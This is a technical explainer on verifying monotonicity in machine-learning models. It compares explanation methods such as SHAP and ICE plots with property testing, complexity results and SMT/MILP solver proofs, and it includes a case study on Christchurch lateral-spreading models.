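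A theorem about the worst model in a class might not matter for the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets, and trained ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per data set, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network at 20 values. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and how sensitive the output was to the feature. They tried to predict both results from the attributions.

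SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, which would make the local gradient more representative.

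They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For a group of ten features, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to give a more than 90% chance of detecting when a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The method gives no false positives, because it reports only changes observed in the runs. However, the limit on how fast the output can change must be established separately, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

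### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, don't start from a particular question about the model. They ask whether an explanation narrows down the possible models at all:

1. The reader knows that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees of depth three or less.
2. The reader sees the prediction for one input x₀ and keeps every function in the class that gives this prediction.
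3. The reader sees the explanation and keeps only the functions that would also have received it.
4. The explanation is informative if the functions left after step 3 form a less complex set than those left after step 2.

They measure complexity by how well a set of functions F can fit random labels (its Rademacher complexity):

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The n inputs xᵢ are random, and a coin toss sets each label σᵢ to +1 or −1. Rₙ is high if, for almost any set of labels, F contains a function that fits them.

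By this definition, interventional SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can fit any labels at n random inputs by giving each one a tiny leaf that contains no inputs sharing a feature value with x₀. Its other leaves can then produce the required SHAP values. So the SHAP values at x₀ don't constrain the tree's predictions at those n inputs.

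Limiting a tree's depth restores some information. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. SHAP is complete, so its values and the prediction together determine the average prediction. If a tree needs all its leaves to fit the labels, there are few ways for it to also produce the right average, so some sets of labels become impossible. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for every fixed K, provided n is large enough. When K is small, however, the tree is also easy to check directly; a tree of depth three, for example, has at most eight leaves.

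SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP dependence plot can certify an additive model, but only if it shows every step of each term's curve. One explanation gives only one point on each curve, and with unlimited depth there can be further steps between any two plotted points. Günther and colleagues note that their negative results extend to any number of explanations, though they leave open how many would be enough when a single one is informative.

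An explanation that covers a whole region can work for trees of every depth. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and no late payments", together with the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same classification as x₀. For trees of unlimited depth, the anchor is informative if the share is 100% but not if it is 99.9%, because a deep tree can fit all n labels inside the remaining 0.1%. But the claim that the share is 100% is itself a "for all" statement, and must be proved before anyone can rely on it.

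An explanation can be uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition and still reveal a violation. A negative slope at one input refutes monotonicity, but if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs, the slope counts as uninformative because the functions that remain are just as complex as before, even though none of them is monotone. The standard for "informative" is also low, since any reduction in complexity meets it. Their conclusion that current explanations of single predictions are hard to accept for audits or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act is therefore strongest when the explanation is supposed to show that a model complies.

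### A summary that would work, and what it costs

A summary can certify any model if it reports the right quantity. For monotonicity in feature j, that quantity is the smallest change in the prediction, over the whole required domain, when j rises and the other features stay fixed. The model is monotone in j exactly when this single number isn't negative. A sample can give a good estimate of the averages that PD, ALE and SHAP report, but not of this minimum, because one unseen input may determine it.

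How many queries would the minimum take? Suppose the model has n yes-or-no features and an output of 0 or 1, and a checker can run it but knows nothing else about it. If the output is 0 for every input, the model is monotone. Now suppose the output changes to 1 at a single input z, which can be any input where feature j is 0. Raising feature j from z then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the changed model is not monotone in j.

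These two models differ only at z. A checker who hasn't queried z has seen only zeros and can't tell which of the two models is being checked. To certify the first model, the checker has to query all 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs that could be z. For monotonicity in all the features at once, z can be any input except the all-ones input, so the checker has to query 2ⁿ − 1 inputs.

With 60 features, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is about 5.8 × 10¹⁷. At a million queries a second, that many queries would take about 18,000 years. Choosing the queries at random doesn't solve this, because a checker who stops halfway misses a randomly placed z half the time.

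The argument applies to every summary calculated from predictions, including those not yet invented. Zero SHAP values on the whole extended support do prove that a feature has no effect, but calculating them requires predictions for all the combinations of feature values. Knowing the model's structure reduces the number of predictions needed. If the checker knows that the model is additive in feature j, two queries that differ only in that feature are enough to determine whether it has an effect.

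### Tolerating a small share of violations

The checker can examine far fewer predictions if it only has to recognise models with many violations. Computer scientists call this property testing. They measure a model's distance from monotonicity by the smallest share of its 2ⁿ outputs that would have to change to make it monotone. If that share is at least ε, the model is ε-far from monotone. A tester must accept a monotone model and reject an ε-far one, with a probability of at least 2/3 in each case. It may give either answer for any other model. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as desired.

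Random sampling is enough to test the rule for one feature. The inputs form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in that feature, and repairing the model means changing one output in each violating pair. If the model is 1%-far, at least 1% of its outputs must change, so at least 2% of the pairs violate the rule. A tester who compares 228 random pairs then finds a violation at least 99% of the time, whether the model has 20 features or 2,000.

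Testing monotonicity in all the features together is harder. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*, review more than two decades of work on it. In 1998, Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron analysed a tester that picks a random input, flips one random feature and checks whether the output moves the wrong way. The number of queries it needs is proportional to n/ε. Later testers also compare inputs that differ in many features, and Khot, Minzer and Safra showed that about √n/ε² queries are then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ε fixed, a model with a hundred times as many features needs about ten times as many queries.

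In November 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that no tester can do much better, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. For any constant c > 0, there is an ε for which every tester needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries. The best earlier lower bound for such testers was about the cube root of n.

The proof uses two families of models that look alike. In both, random conditions that each involve about √n features sort some of the inputs into regions. The share of inputs in these regions can be small, but it doesn't shrink towards zero as n grows. In the first family, the output is constant within each region, and the whole model is monotone. In the second, the output in each region equals one secret feature or its opposite, with the same secret feature used for all regions, and the chance that the model is far from monotone doesn't shrink towards zero either. A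 tester can tell the families apart only by comparing two inputs from the same region that differ in the secret feature. Changing many more than √n features at once usually leads out of the region, so each query tests only about √n of the n candidates, and the tester needs about √n queries. A tester can reduce this number by learning which features a region's conditions leave free, so the construction nests regions inside one another to limit that advantage.

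### Why "far from monotone" leaves out rare violations

The model that returns 1 only at z is not monotone, but changing one output would make it so. Its distance from monotonicity is therefore 2⁻ⁿ, and a tester with ε = 0.01 may accept it. With 60 features, a model can need changes to more than 10¹⁶ outputs and still not be 1%-far from monotone. Setting ε to 2⁻ⁿ would cover models with a single violation, but the tester's √n/ε² queries would then outnumber the inputs, so checking every input would be quicker.

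The distance also gives every combination of feature values the same weight, although most combinations never occur. Suppose all real applicants fall into a billion of the 2⁶⁰ combinations, which is less than a billionth of the total. A model could violate monotonicity for every real applicant and still be extremely close to monotone by this measure.

One remedy is to weight the inputs by how often they occur. For a single feature, this takes no extra queries, because a tester can draw rows from the data and flip the feature. For all the features together, *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of queries becomes exponential in n again if the tester knows the distribution only through samples. If the features are independent, roughly √n queries are still enough, so correlation causes difficulty here as it did for PD. The paper also studies testers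 that may abstain when the data don't fit their assumptions. If such a tester is designed for uniformly distributed inputs and fixes its queries in advance, the number it needs still grows exponentially with at least the fourth root of n.

The √n bound also applies only to yes-or-no outputs. For models that output numbers, such as risk scores, *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) proves that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to n when all inputs are equally likely.

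Estimating the distance itself is also hard. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) shows that testers that fix their queries in advance need a number of queries exponential in the fourth root of n to tell models close to monotone from models far from it. So a reviewer who would accept a few violations across all the features can't easily confirm that there are only a few. For one feature, the random pairs above do provide such an estimate.

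### Does access to the weights help?

The argument with the hidden input z assumes the checker cannot look inside the model. A neural network can produce the 1 at z with a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if the result is negative. Each feature gets a weight of +1 if it is 1 in z and −1 if it is 0, and the constant is set so that the result is 1 at z. At every other yes-or-no input, the result is zero or less. A checker who can read the weights can therefore get z from their signs, whereas finding the violation only by running the network may take 2ⁿ⁻¹ queries.

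Larger networks combine many units, and their weights are much harder to interpret. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. In September 2026, Wurm gave a more explicit proof for monotonicity in one feature. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is co-NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP.

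Here the "no" answer is that the network isn't monotone. The short proof uses two copies of the network, one for each input of a violating pair, and lists which units are active (above zero) in each copy. Once that list is fixed, both copies are linear functions of their inputs, so finding a violating pair is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The hard part is finding the right list, because a network with k units can have as many as 2²ᵏ possible lists.

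The proof that the problem is hard uses Wurm's earlier construction, which turns a logical formula into a network with an extra input. The network is monotone in that input exactly when no assignment of the formula's variables makes it true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 three-term clauses becomes a network of about 1,200 units. A checker that was fast for every ReLU network could therefore quickly decide whether such formulas can be true. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

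The result also limits certificates, however long they take to find. When a ReLU network is not monotone, there is always a short proof of the violation. If every monotone network also had a short summary from which a reader with access to the weights could quickly confirm that it is monotone, the classes NP and co-NP would be equal. Most computer scientists doubt that too, so some monotone networks probably have no short proof that they are monotone.

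A particular trained network may still be easy to check, because co-NP-completeness describes how checking time grows for the worst networks of each size. The proof constructs such networks from logical formulas, and nobody has shown that training on credit data produces anything like them. The result also doesn't establish the size at which checking becomes impractical. In Wurm's classification, monotonicity has the same complexity as certifying that small changes to an input leave a network's classification unchanged, so solvers built for that task can check monotonicity too.

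The difficulty also depends on the type of unit. For networks with smooth units, such as sigmoids, Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a polynomial statement holds for all real numbers, a problem that may be harder than anything in co-NP. Wurm thinks this is why existing monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise-linear networks or don't guarantee an answer.

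A developer can avoid the worst case by choosing a design that forces the network to be monotone. For example, if a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising any feature cannot lower the output. A reviewer can confirm this by reading each weight once, without running the network.

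## What can refute or prove the property instead?

One pair of inputs is enough to refute monotonicity, and a program can search for such a pair far more thoroughly than a person looking at plots. Proving monotonicity requires either a training method that rules out violations or a solver that covers every possible input to the trained model. By 2026, solvers could settle a related question, whether a feature can change a model's decision, for models with up to 800 trees.

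### Random checks

The check that takes the least computation draws rows at random, computes an ICE curve for each and counts the curves that fall. If a share p of all rows has a falling curve, the chance that none of n independent rows has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So if none of 3,000 rows has a falling curve, p is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n. The 100 rows that Yakushev and colleagues used for each data set can lower the limit only to about 3%.

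This result certifies a weaker property than monotonicity: for at least 99.9% of rows from the same source, the prediction never falls from one tested value to a higher one. If the lender later expands to younger customers, the result doesn't cover them. The tested rows must also not have been used in training. Using training rows made little difference when drawing a PD or ALE curve, but it matters here because some training methods remove violations at those rows and leave them elsewhere.

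The check can miss failures that affect only a small group. If one applicant in 2,000 is self-employed and under 25, a model could lower the scores of everyone in that group and still pass 22% of the time. An analyst who knows about such a group in advance can sample it separately. Tightening the overall limit to one in a million takes 3 million rows, or 300 million model runs with 100 grid values per row.

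### Searching for the worst curve

In a random check, most of the model runs go to curves without a fall. Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, search for the worst curve instead. They score each curve f(t) by its distance from the nearest monotone curve h(t):

U = min over monotone h of ∫ (f(t) − h(t))² dt

Suppose an ICE curve has the values 0, 5 and 3. The nearest curve that never falls is 0, 4, 4, and the squared gaps between the two add up to a score of 2. A curve with the values 0, 1 and 9 never falls, so its score is zero. Analysts often pick out curves by their variance, which would rank the 0, 1, 9 curve first, and they could miss the violation in the 0, 5, 3 curve.

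Inouye and colleagues trained a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network on German loan applications, each with a test accuracy of about 62%. Among the curves for 100 random applicants, even the least monotone ones from the two tree models were nearly monotone, while the network's least monotone curve was far from monotone. PD and ICE plots chosen by variance did not show this difference. A reviewer who needs strict monotonicity would reject a nearly monotone model too, but the score shows how serious the violation is and where it lies.

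The method can also change several features at once, which is useful for exploring a model but can mislead someone checking monotonicity. The function x₁² + x₂² increases with each feature when both are positive. But if x₁ goes from 0 to 1 while x₂ goes from 1 to 0, the function falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises again. Only curves that change one feature alone can test monotonicity in that feature.

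To keep the plots realistic, the analyst can estimate how densely the data cover each region and cut off the curves where the density is too low. This limits the search to roughly the data support.

For a random forest, the search found a direction with a score of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions scored 0.0007. On artificial models whose worst direction was known, it found that direction in at least 97% of cases. But the search isn't exhaustive, so finding no fall doesn't prove that there is none. A deep but very narrow dip can also have a low score.

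### Using a simple model to find test cases

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, choose test cases with the help of a decision tree that imitates the model. They call this verification-based testing:

1. Run the model on a set of mostly random inputs and train a single decision tree to reproduce its predictions.
2. Translate the tree into a formula and look for a violation with an SMT solver. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and such a solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.
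3. Run the original model on the pair of inputs that the solver returns. If the prediction falls there too, the pair is a real counterexample.
4. If it doesn't, generate similar pairs and pairs from other branches of the tree, and test those.
5. If none of them works, add the model's predictions for these inputs to the tree's training data, retrain the tree and go back to step 2.

In their example, a tree sets the size of a loan from the applicant's income, in thousands, and the length of the applicant's contract. An income of 30 is enough for a high loan if the contract length is below 10. If it is 10 or more, a high loan requires an income of 50, and applicants who earn less get a medium loan. The solver finds an applicant with an income of 30 whose loan drops from high to medium when the contract length rises from 9 to 10. The five rows of training data contain no such drop.

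Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine types of model on ten data sets and tested all 90 models, with a limit of about 1,000 test cases each. Their method, verification-based testing, found violations in 68. Adaptive random testing, which spreads random test cases evenly over the input space, found them in 58, and a standard tool for random testing found them in 42. The two random methods found violations in nine models that verification-based testing missed. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were inaccurate, and the decision trees that verification-based testing uses to imitate the models probably did so badly.

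No method found a violation in the remaining 13 models, and nobody knows whether they are monotone. Even if the solver proves that the imitating tree is monotone, the original model may not be.

Ten of the 90 models came from LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, with its monotonicity constraints switched on. Verification-based testing found violations in two of them, and the random methods found none. So switching on the constraints does not by itself certify that a model is monotonic, and someone should still check the trained model.

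### Building monotonicity into boosted trees

The software enforces constraints of this kind as it grows each tree. The developer marks a feature as increasing or decreasing. In the usual method, if a tree splits on an increasing feature, the branch for higher values must get a prediction at least as high as the other branch. In all later splits, leaves on the lower-value branch can't go above the midpoint between the two predictions, and leaves on the higher-value branch can't go below it.

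Suppose a split on late payments gives predictions of 2 and 6, with a midpoint of 4. Without the second rule, later splits on income could give low-income applicants 5 on the lower branch and 3 on the upper one, so their predictions would fall as late payments increased. With the rule, every applicant gets at most 4 on the lower branch and at least 4 on the upper one. Each tree is therefore monotone, and so is their sum.

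The midpoint rule also excludes some monotone trees. For example, it excludes the earlier tree that gives 0 or 10 points for few late payments and 1 or 11 for many, because no midpoint can be both above 10 and below 1. The software can still learn the same function by splitting on income first.

Constraints reduce accuracy more when the real relationship isn't monotone. scikit-learn's *Monotonic Constraints* gives an example with 1,000 artificial data points that follow a rising trend with waves. The constrained model follows the trend and ignores the waves, which would help if the waves were noise, but here they are part of the formula that generated the data. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, reports that constraining three of four features lowered an earthquake-hazard model's accuracy by 13 percentage points.

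### Restricting the signs of a network's weights

If a ReLU network needs to be monotone in only some features, it is enough for the developer to rule out negative weights on those features and in all later layers.

The restriction excludes many useful functions. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han et al., 2020) points out that ReLU networks with non-negative weights are always convex, so their slopes can never decrease. If the first late payment adds 5 points to the risk score, every later one must add at least 5, so the network can't represent a risk that rises quickly and then levels off.

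Other designs avoid this limit, such as deep lattice networks, which build the function from interpolated tables. Liu and colleagues fitted 27 formulas in two variables with non-negative networks, deep lattice networks and their own method. Their method, which trains an ordinary network and proves monotonicity afterwards, had the smallest average error.

### Letting a solver cover every input

To check a property after training, an analyst gives a solver a description of the model and the negation of the property. For monotonicity, the solver searches for two inputs that differ only in the feature, where the input with the higher value gets the lower prediction. Any such pair is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the model is monotone on the stated domain.

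Take a model that adds up two trees:

- Tree 1 gives 10 points to applicants with no late payments. With one or more, it gives 14 points if income is below 30,000 and 8 points otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds 3 points for two or more late payments and nothing for fewer.

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income below 30,000 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Income of 30,000 or more | 10 | 8 | 11 |
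| PD, if half the applicants are in each group | 10 | 11 | 14 |

The PD curve rises throughout. The solver gets these conditions, with whole numbers of late payments from 0 to 3 and incomes from 0 to 200,000:

a ≤ b and f(a, income) > f(b, income)

The solver can rule out most cases without trying individual inputs. If a and b are both at least 1, tree 1 gives both inputs the same points because their income is the same, and tree 2's points don't fall from a to b. If both are 0, the score stays the same. So the score can fall only if a is 0, which gives a score of 10, and b is at least 1. The score at b is then 14 or 8 from tree 1, plus 0 or 3 from tree 2. Only 8 + 0 is below 10, and it requires an income of at least 30,000 and exactly one late payment. The solver returns a = 0, b = 1 and an income such as 30,000. Running the model on this pair of inputs confirms that the score falls from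 10 to 8.

If tree 2 is changed to add its 3 points from the first late payment onwards, the lowest possible score at b becomes 8 + 3 = 11, and no combination satisfies the conditions. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the new model is monotone for every income in the range.

Real models have far more combinations, but the number is finite because each tree has finitely many leaves. An SMT solver will therefore always reach an answer if it has enough time.

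Many tools instead use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. For trees, each threshold has a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the input is below it, and further variables select one leaf per tree. The program contains two copies of the model, whose inputs a and b share every feature except the one under test, and the solver minimises f(b) − f(a).

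That minimum is the one number that would certify any model. In the example it is −2 for the first version and 0 for the second, since a and b may be equal. The solver doesn't always have to find the minimum exactly, because it maintains a lower limit on it while running, and the proof is complete once that limit reaches zero.

### Checking one tree at a time

A sum of monotone functions is monotone, so if an analyst checks each tree separately and all of them pass, the whole model is monotone. For a constrained model with 100 trees, Kumar found that this took 0.6 seconds in total. Comparing two copies of the full model took 480 seconds and gave the same answer.

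Passing the check proves that a model is monotone, but a monotone model can still fail it. In the second version of the two-tree model, tree 1 still falls from 10 to 8 for applicants with higher incomes, so it fails the check. But tree 2 always makes up for the fall, so the model is monotone. A failed tree check therefore doesn't show that the model isn't monotone, and the analyst has to examine the trees together. Sometimes examining a small group is enough, because the argument about sums also applies to groups of trees.

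The method suits models trained under the constraints described above, since each of their trees should be monotone. It can quickly catch faults like those in the two LightGBM models. In an unconstrained model with hundreds of trees, at least one tree will usually not be monotone.

### Proofs for neural networks

Two papers from 2020 brought solvers to monotonicity in ordinary ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues start from a network with one hidden layer:

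f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The network's slope in feature j is the sum of aᵢwᵢⱼ over the active units. Suppose three units contribute +2, −1 and −1.5 to the slope when active. The slope is negative if the last two are active, with or without the first. A MILP solver can determine whether any input in the domain activates both, using one variable of 0 or 1 for each unit. The solver minimises the slope, and the network is monotone in feature j if the minimum isn't negative.

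Liu and colleagues combine this check with training. They penalise negative slopes at 1,024 random points in each training step, then run the solver on the trained network. If the proof fails, they train again with a larger penalty. The penalty alone cannot guarantee the property because it covers only sampled points.

For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the layers into pairs and check each pair separately. Passing every check is again sufficient but not necessary for the network to be monotone. If one pair reverses the direction of a feature and the next reverses it back, the whole network is monotone although both pairs fail. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training every pair to be monotone. They considered exact solutions impractical for problems with around 1,000 whole-number variables.

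They also give a case in which plots of single features mislead. A network trained on COMPAS, a data set of scores for the risk of reoffending, had to be monotone in 4 of its 13 features. For one person, all four ICE curves looked right, but changing several of these features together moved the prediction the wrong way. If the analyst makes the same changes one at a time, at least one step must move the prediction the wrong way. That step starts from a different combination of feature values, so it doesn't appear on any of the person's four curves.

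*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. For each new input, a solver finds the highest prediction among all inputs that have an equal or lower value of the monotone feature and are otherwise identical, and the system returns that prediction. In the first two-tree model, the scores 10, 8, 11 and 11, listed in order of rising income, would become 10, 10, 11 and 11. The corrected score can't fall as the feature rises, because raising the feature only adds inputs to the set the solver searches.

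They tested this on four data sets. In the data set on cars' fuel consumption, up to half of the rows had a violation in the original network, and for some features in other data sets, up to 98% did. The correction left the accuracy at 85% for predicting heart disease and 84% for predicting income. It added a few seconds to each prediction in the fuel data. Finding the largest violation for a single feature anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes.

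Sivaraman and colleagues also added counterexamples to the training data, which improved the models but did not guarantee monotonicity. The guarantee comes from the correction, so it applies only if the lender runs the solver for every applicant.

### How large a model can a solver handle?

Considerably larger checks are now feasible for tree models. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) searches for "glitches", places where the prediction jumps one way and back again as one feature rises slightly. In a breast cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as the cells' outlines became more irregular. Three oncologists confirmed this was an anomaly.

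Every glitch violates monotonicity, because the prediction both rises and falls. But a prediction that only falls also violates monotonicity and has no glitch, so proving that a model is free of glitches does not prove that it is monotonic. At the time, Chandra and colleagues knew of no tool that automatically checked tree ensembles for monotonicity.

Their MILP search handled most models with up to 1,000 trees and hundreds of features within about an hour and a half. They also tried an SMT solver, Z3, on the same questions. On one diabetes model, the MILP solver averaged 0.8 seconds per feature and Z3 averaged 19 minutes. On 10 of the 15 models, Z3 did not finish any features within the time limit. Kumar used Z3 successfully, but on models with only four features.

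Other researchers study whether changing a feature can change a classifier's decision while everything else stays fixed. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can give up some precision for speed. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) to compare the outputs of two copies of the model whose inputs differ only in that feature. If the path to a leaf never tests the feature, either both copies reach that leaf or neither does, so the leaf cancels out of the comparison. In practice, a large fraction of leaves cancel, which makes the method faster.

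Varshney and colleagues ran 1,290 checks on models with 4 to 800 trees, using one processor core and a limit of one hour per check. Their tool finished all of them, while the tool by Ahmad and colleagues ran out of time on 205 and an older MILP method ran out on 153. On models with more than two classes, Varshney's tool finished all 538 checks, and the MILP method ran out of time on 256.

These times are for checks on decisions. A proof shows that the feature can't move an applicant from a clear "yes" to a clear "no", but the score may still change. The question is NP-hard even if every tree has only one split, because the other features' contributions have to add up to a score near the decision threshold. To check monotonicity, an analyst would keep the two copies of the model and change only the final condition. The shortcut for leaves would still work, but the published times don't show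 how fast this check would be.

A yes-or-no answer is also the same whether one applicant is sensitive or a million are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) instead measures how much of the input space is sensitive.

### Keeping counterexamples close to the data

A solver can return any input in the domain, including impossible applicants. Varshney and colleagues use two techniques to get more realistic pairs. The first favors inputs with common feature values by multiplying the values' frequencies in the data. This treats the features as independent, so it works less well when they are correlated. The second looks for combinations of ranges, over up to three features, that contain no data, and excludes them from the search.

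Together, the techniques reduced the average distance between the counterexamples and the nearest data from 0.57 to 0.17. They found a closer counterexample than the ordinary search in about 86% of cases.

The techniques differ in what a "no counterexample" result would prove. A preference for common values changes which counterexample the solver returns, but not whether one exists. Excluding boxes shrinks the domain, so if the solver then finds nothing, the proof doesn't cover the excluded boxes, and some of them may contain realistic applicants who are missing from the data. The certificate should therefore list the excluded boxes so that a reviewer can object to any of them.

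### What a proof leaves open

Every proof holds only for the domain someone has specified. Kumar used rounded ranges that contain 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in the data, and the results do not cover sites outside those ranges.

The formula must also match the software that makes the predictions. XGBoost stores numbers with 32-bit precision, while an SMT solver calculates exactly, so the two can place an input very close to a threshold on different sides of it. Kumar rounds the thresholds and inputs in the formula to 32 bits. XGBoost also stores a constant separately from the trees, and leaving it out would shift every score. Running the model on a counterexample reveals such mistakes, but there is no equally simple test for a proof.

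MILP solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers and allow small violations of the constraints, so if a solver reports that the smallest change is zero, the true value could be slightly negative. An analyst can require a small safety margin or confirm the result with an exact solver. The tree-by-tree proof is more robust because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If every tree's output stays the same or rises, the rounded sum also stays the same or rises, as long as the software always adds the outputs in the same order.

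If the solver runs out of time, it has neither proved nor refuted the property, and the analyst can split the domain into parts, try the tree-by-tree check or train a simpler model. Splitting works because the property holds on the whole domain if every pair of neighbouring values of the feature passes in some part. The parts should therefore divide the ranges of the other features and keep the tested feature's full range.

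Solvers check only the rules that people write down. A proof about late payments doesn't cover income. Kumar's constrained tree model was monotone in the strength of shaking but still broke three other safety rules. A proof also applies to only one version of the model. If the lender retrains the model or changes how the software turns an application into features, the solver has to check it again.

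Nor does a proof make the predictions accurate. Kumar notes that the guarantee concerns the model and not the physical system.

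## What happened when plots and proofs were compared on the same models?

On a set of models that predict earthquake damage, SHAP plots and a solver gave the same result for the most common fault. The solver also found a fault that a grid of 1.6 billion test points had missed. That fault lies where there are almost no data, so its importance depends on the domain where the property must hold.

### An odd pattern in a SHAP plot

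The 2011 Christchurch earthquake liquefied the soil in parts of the city, and in many places the ground slid sideways, which engineers call lateral spreading. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, trained a boosted tree model on 6,505 sites to predict where this happened. Its features were the strength of shaking (peak ground acceleration, in units of gravity, g), groundwater depth, distance to the river, slope and elevation. The model was right for 84% of the test sites.

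Stronger shaking should never make spreading less likely, but the SHAP values for shaking suggested that it sometimes did. One site with shaking of 0.376 g had a SHAP value of +1.29, while another with 0.532 g had −2.05. Hsiao and colleagues traced this to the data, in which 83% of the training sites above 0.52 g had not spread. Many strongly shaken sites were on high ground far from the river. Some labels were also doubtful. Remote images showed sideways movement at a group of sites with moderate shaking, but a damage database based on visible cracks recorded none there.

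The two SHAP values come from different sites, so comparing them proves nothing about monotonicity, though the sign test described earlier might have revealed a violation.

### Four rules and five models

In March 2026, Kumar, a co-author of that study, applied a solver to models trained on 7,291 sites from the same earthquake. These models used the same features except elevation. Kumar wrote down four rules:

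- **A, groundwater:** If groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model must not predict spreading.
- **B, shaking:** Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **C, distance:** If the site is more than 2.5 km from the river and shaking is below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- **D, flat ground:** The same as C, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

The model predicts spreading when the probability is above 50%. Rule B is monotonicity, and the other three limit the output in part of the domain. A model that obeys C also obeys D, because D covers fewer sites.

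| Model | Test accuracy | Rules passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | None |
| Boosted trees, monotone in three features | 69.3% | B |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | None |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | B |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | B, C and D |

About 58% of the sites did not spread, so a model that always predicted "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate. The solver took less than a second per rule to show that the unconstrained boosted model violated it. One rule on an EBM took 22 minutes.

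### Where the plots were right

Kumar drew a SHAP dependence plot for shaking in the unconstrained boosted model and averaged the points in narrow bins. The average drops sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g. The solver confirmed the violation by finding a site whose log-odds of spreading fall by 0.15 when shaking rises across that range. So the plot showed the faulty feature and the range where the fault occurs.

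Kumar adds that this average should rise throughout if the model obeys rule B, but the average can fall even for a monotone model when features interact. Kumar also treats 272 falling segments in the unconstrained EBM's main curve for shaking as a violation, but an EBM's pair terms can offset a fall in its main curve. In both cases the plot was a good reason to suspect the model, but proof required comparing predictions for the same site.

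To compare 33 versions of the models, Kumar took 120 sampled profiles and varied only the shaking in each, which produces ICE curves. All 120 curves fell at some point for the unconstrained boosted models, as did 116 for the unconstrained EBMs. An ordinary ICE plot would therefore have shown, without a solver, that these models violate rule B.

Violations are often this easy to find in unconstrained models. Chandra and colleagues tested 10,000 random points on each of ten tree models and found monotonicity violations at 0.6% to 35% of the points, depending on the model. Even at the lowest rate, a test of 1,000 random points would miss every violation only about 0.2% of the time.

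None of the 120 curves for the constrained models fell. Kumar's term-by-term checks ruled out a fault at other sites, which the curves alone could not do.

### When SHAP ranked groundwater last

Rule A gave a different result. One of Kumar's counterexamples is a site with groundwater at 5.65 m, for which the unconstrained boosted model predicts spreading with 91% probability. These are the SHAP values, in log-odds:

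| Feature | Value at the site | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to river | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

Kumar argues that an engineer would look at the top three rows and find the prediction reasonable. Groundwater depth, the feature named in the rule, ranks last, so an engineer who used the ranking to decide which features to check would probably skip it.

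This is a fair warning about rankings, but SHAP was designed to divide a prediction among the features, not to check whether the prediction obeys a rule with a threshold. To check rule A at this site, the engineer needs only the groundwater depth and the predicted probability, which are both known before anyone calculates a SHAP value. The −0.12 is useful to someone who already knows the rule, because it shows that deep groundwater lowers the predicted risk so little here that the other three features can push it over 50%.

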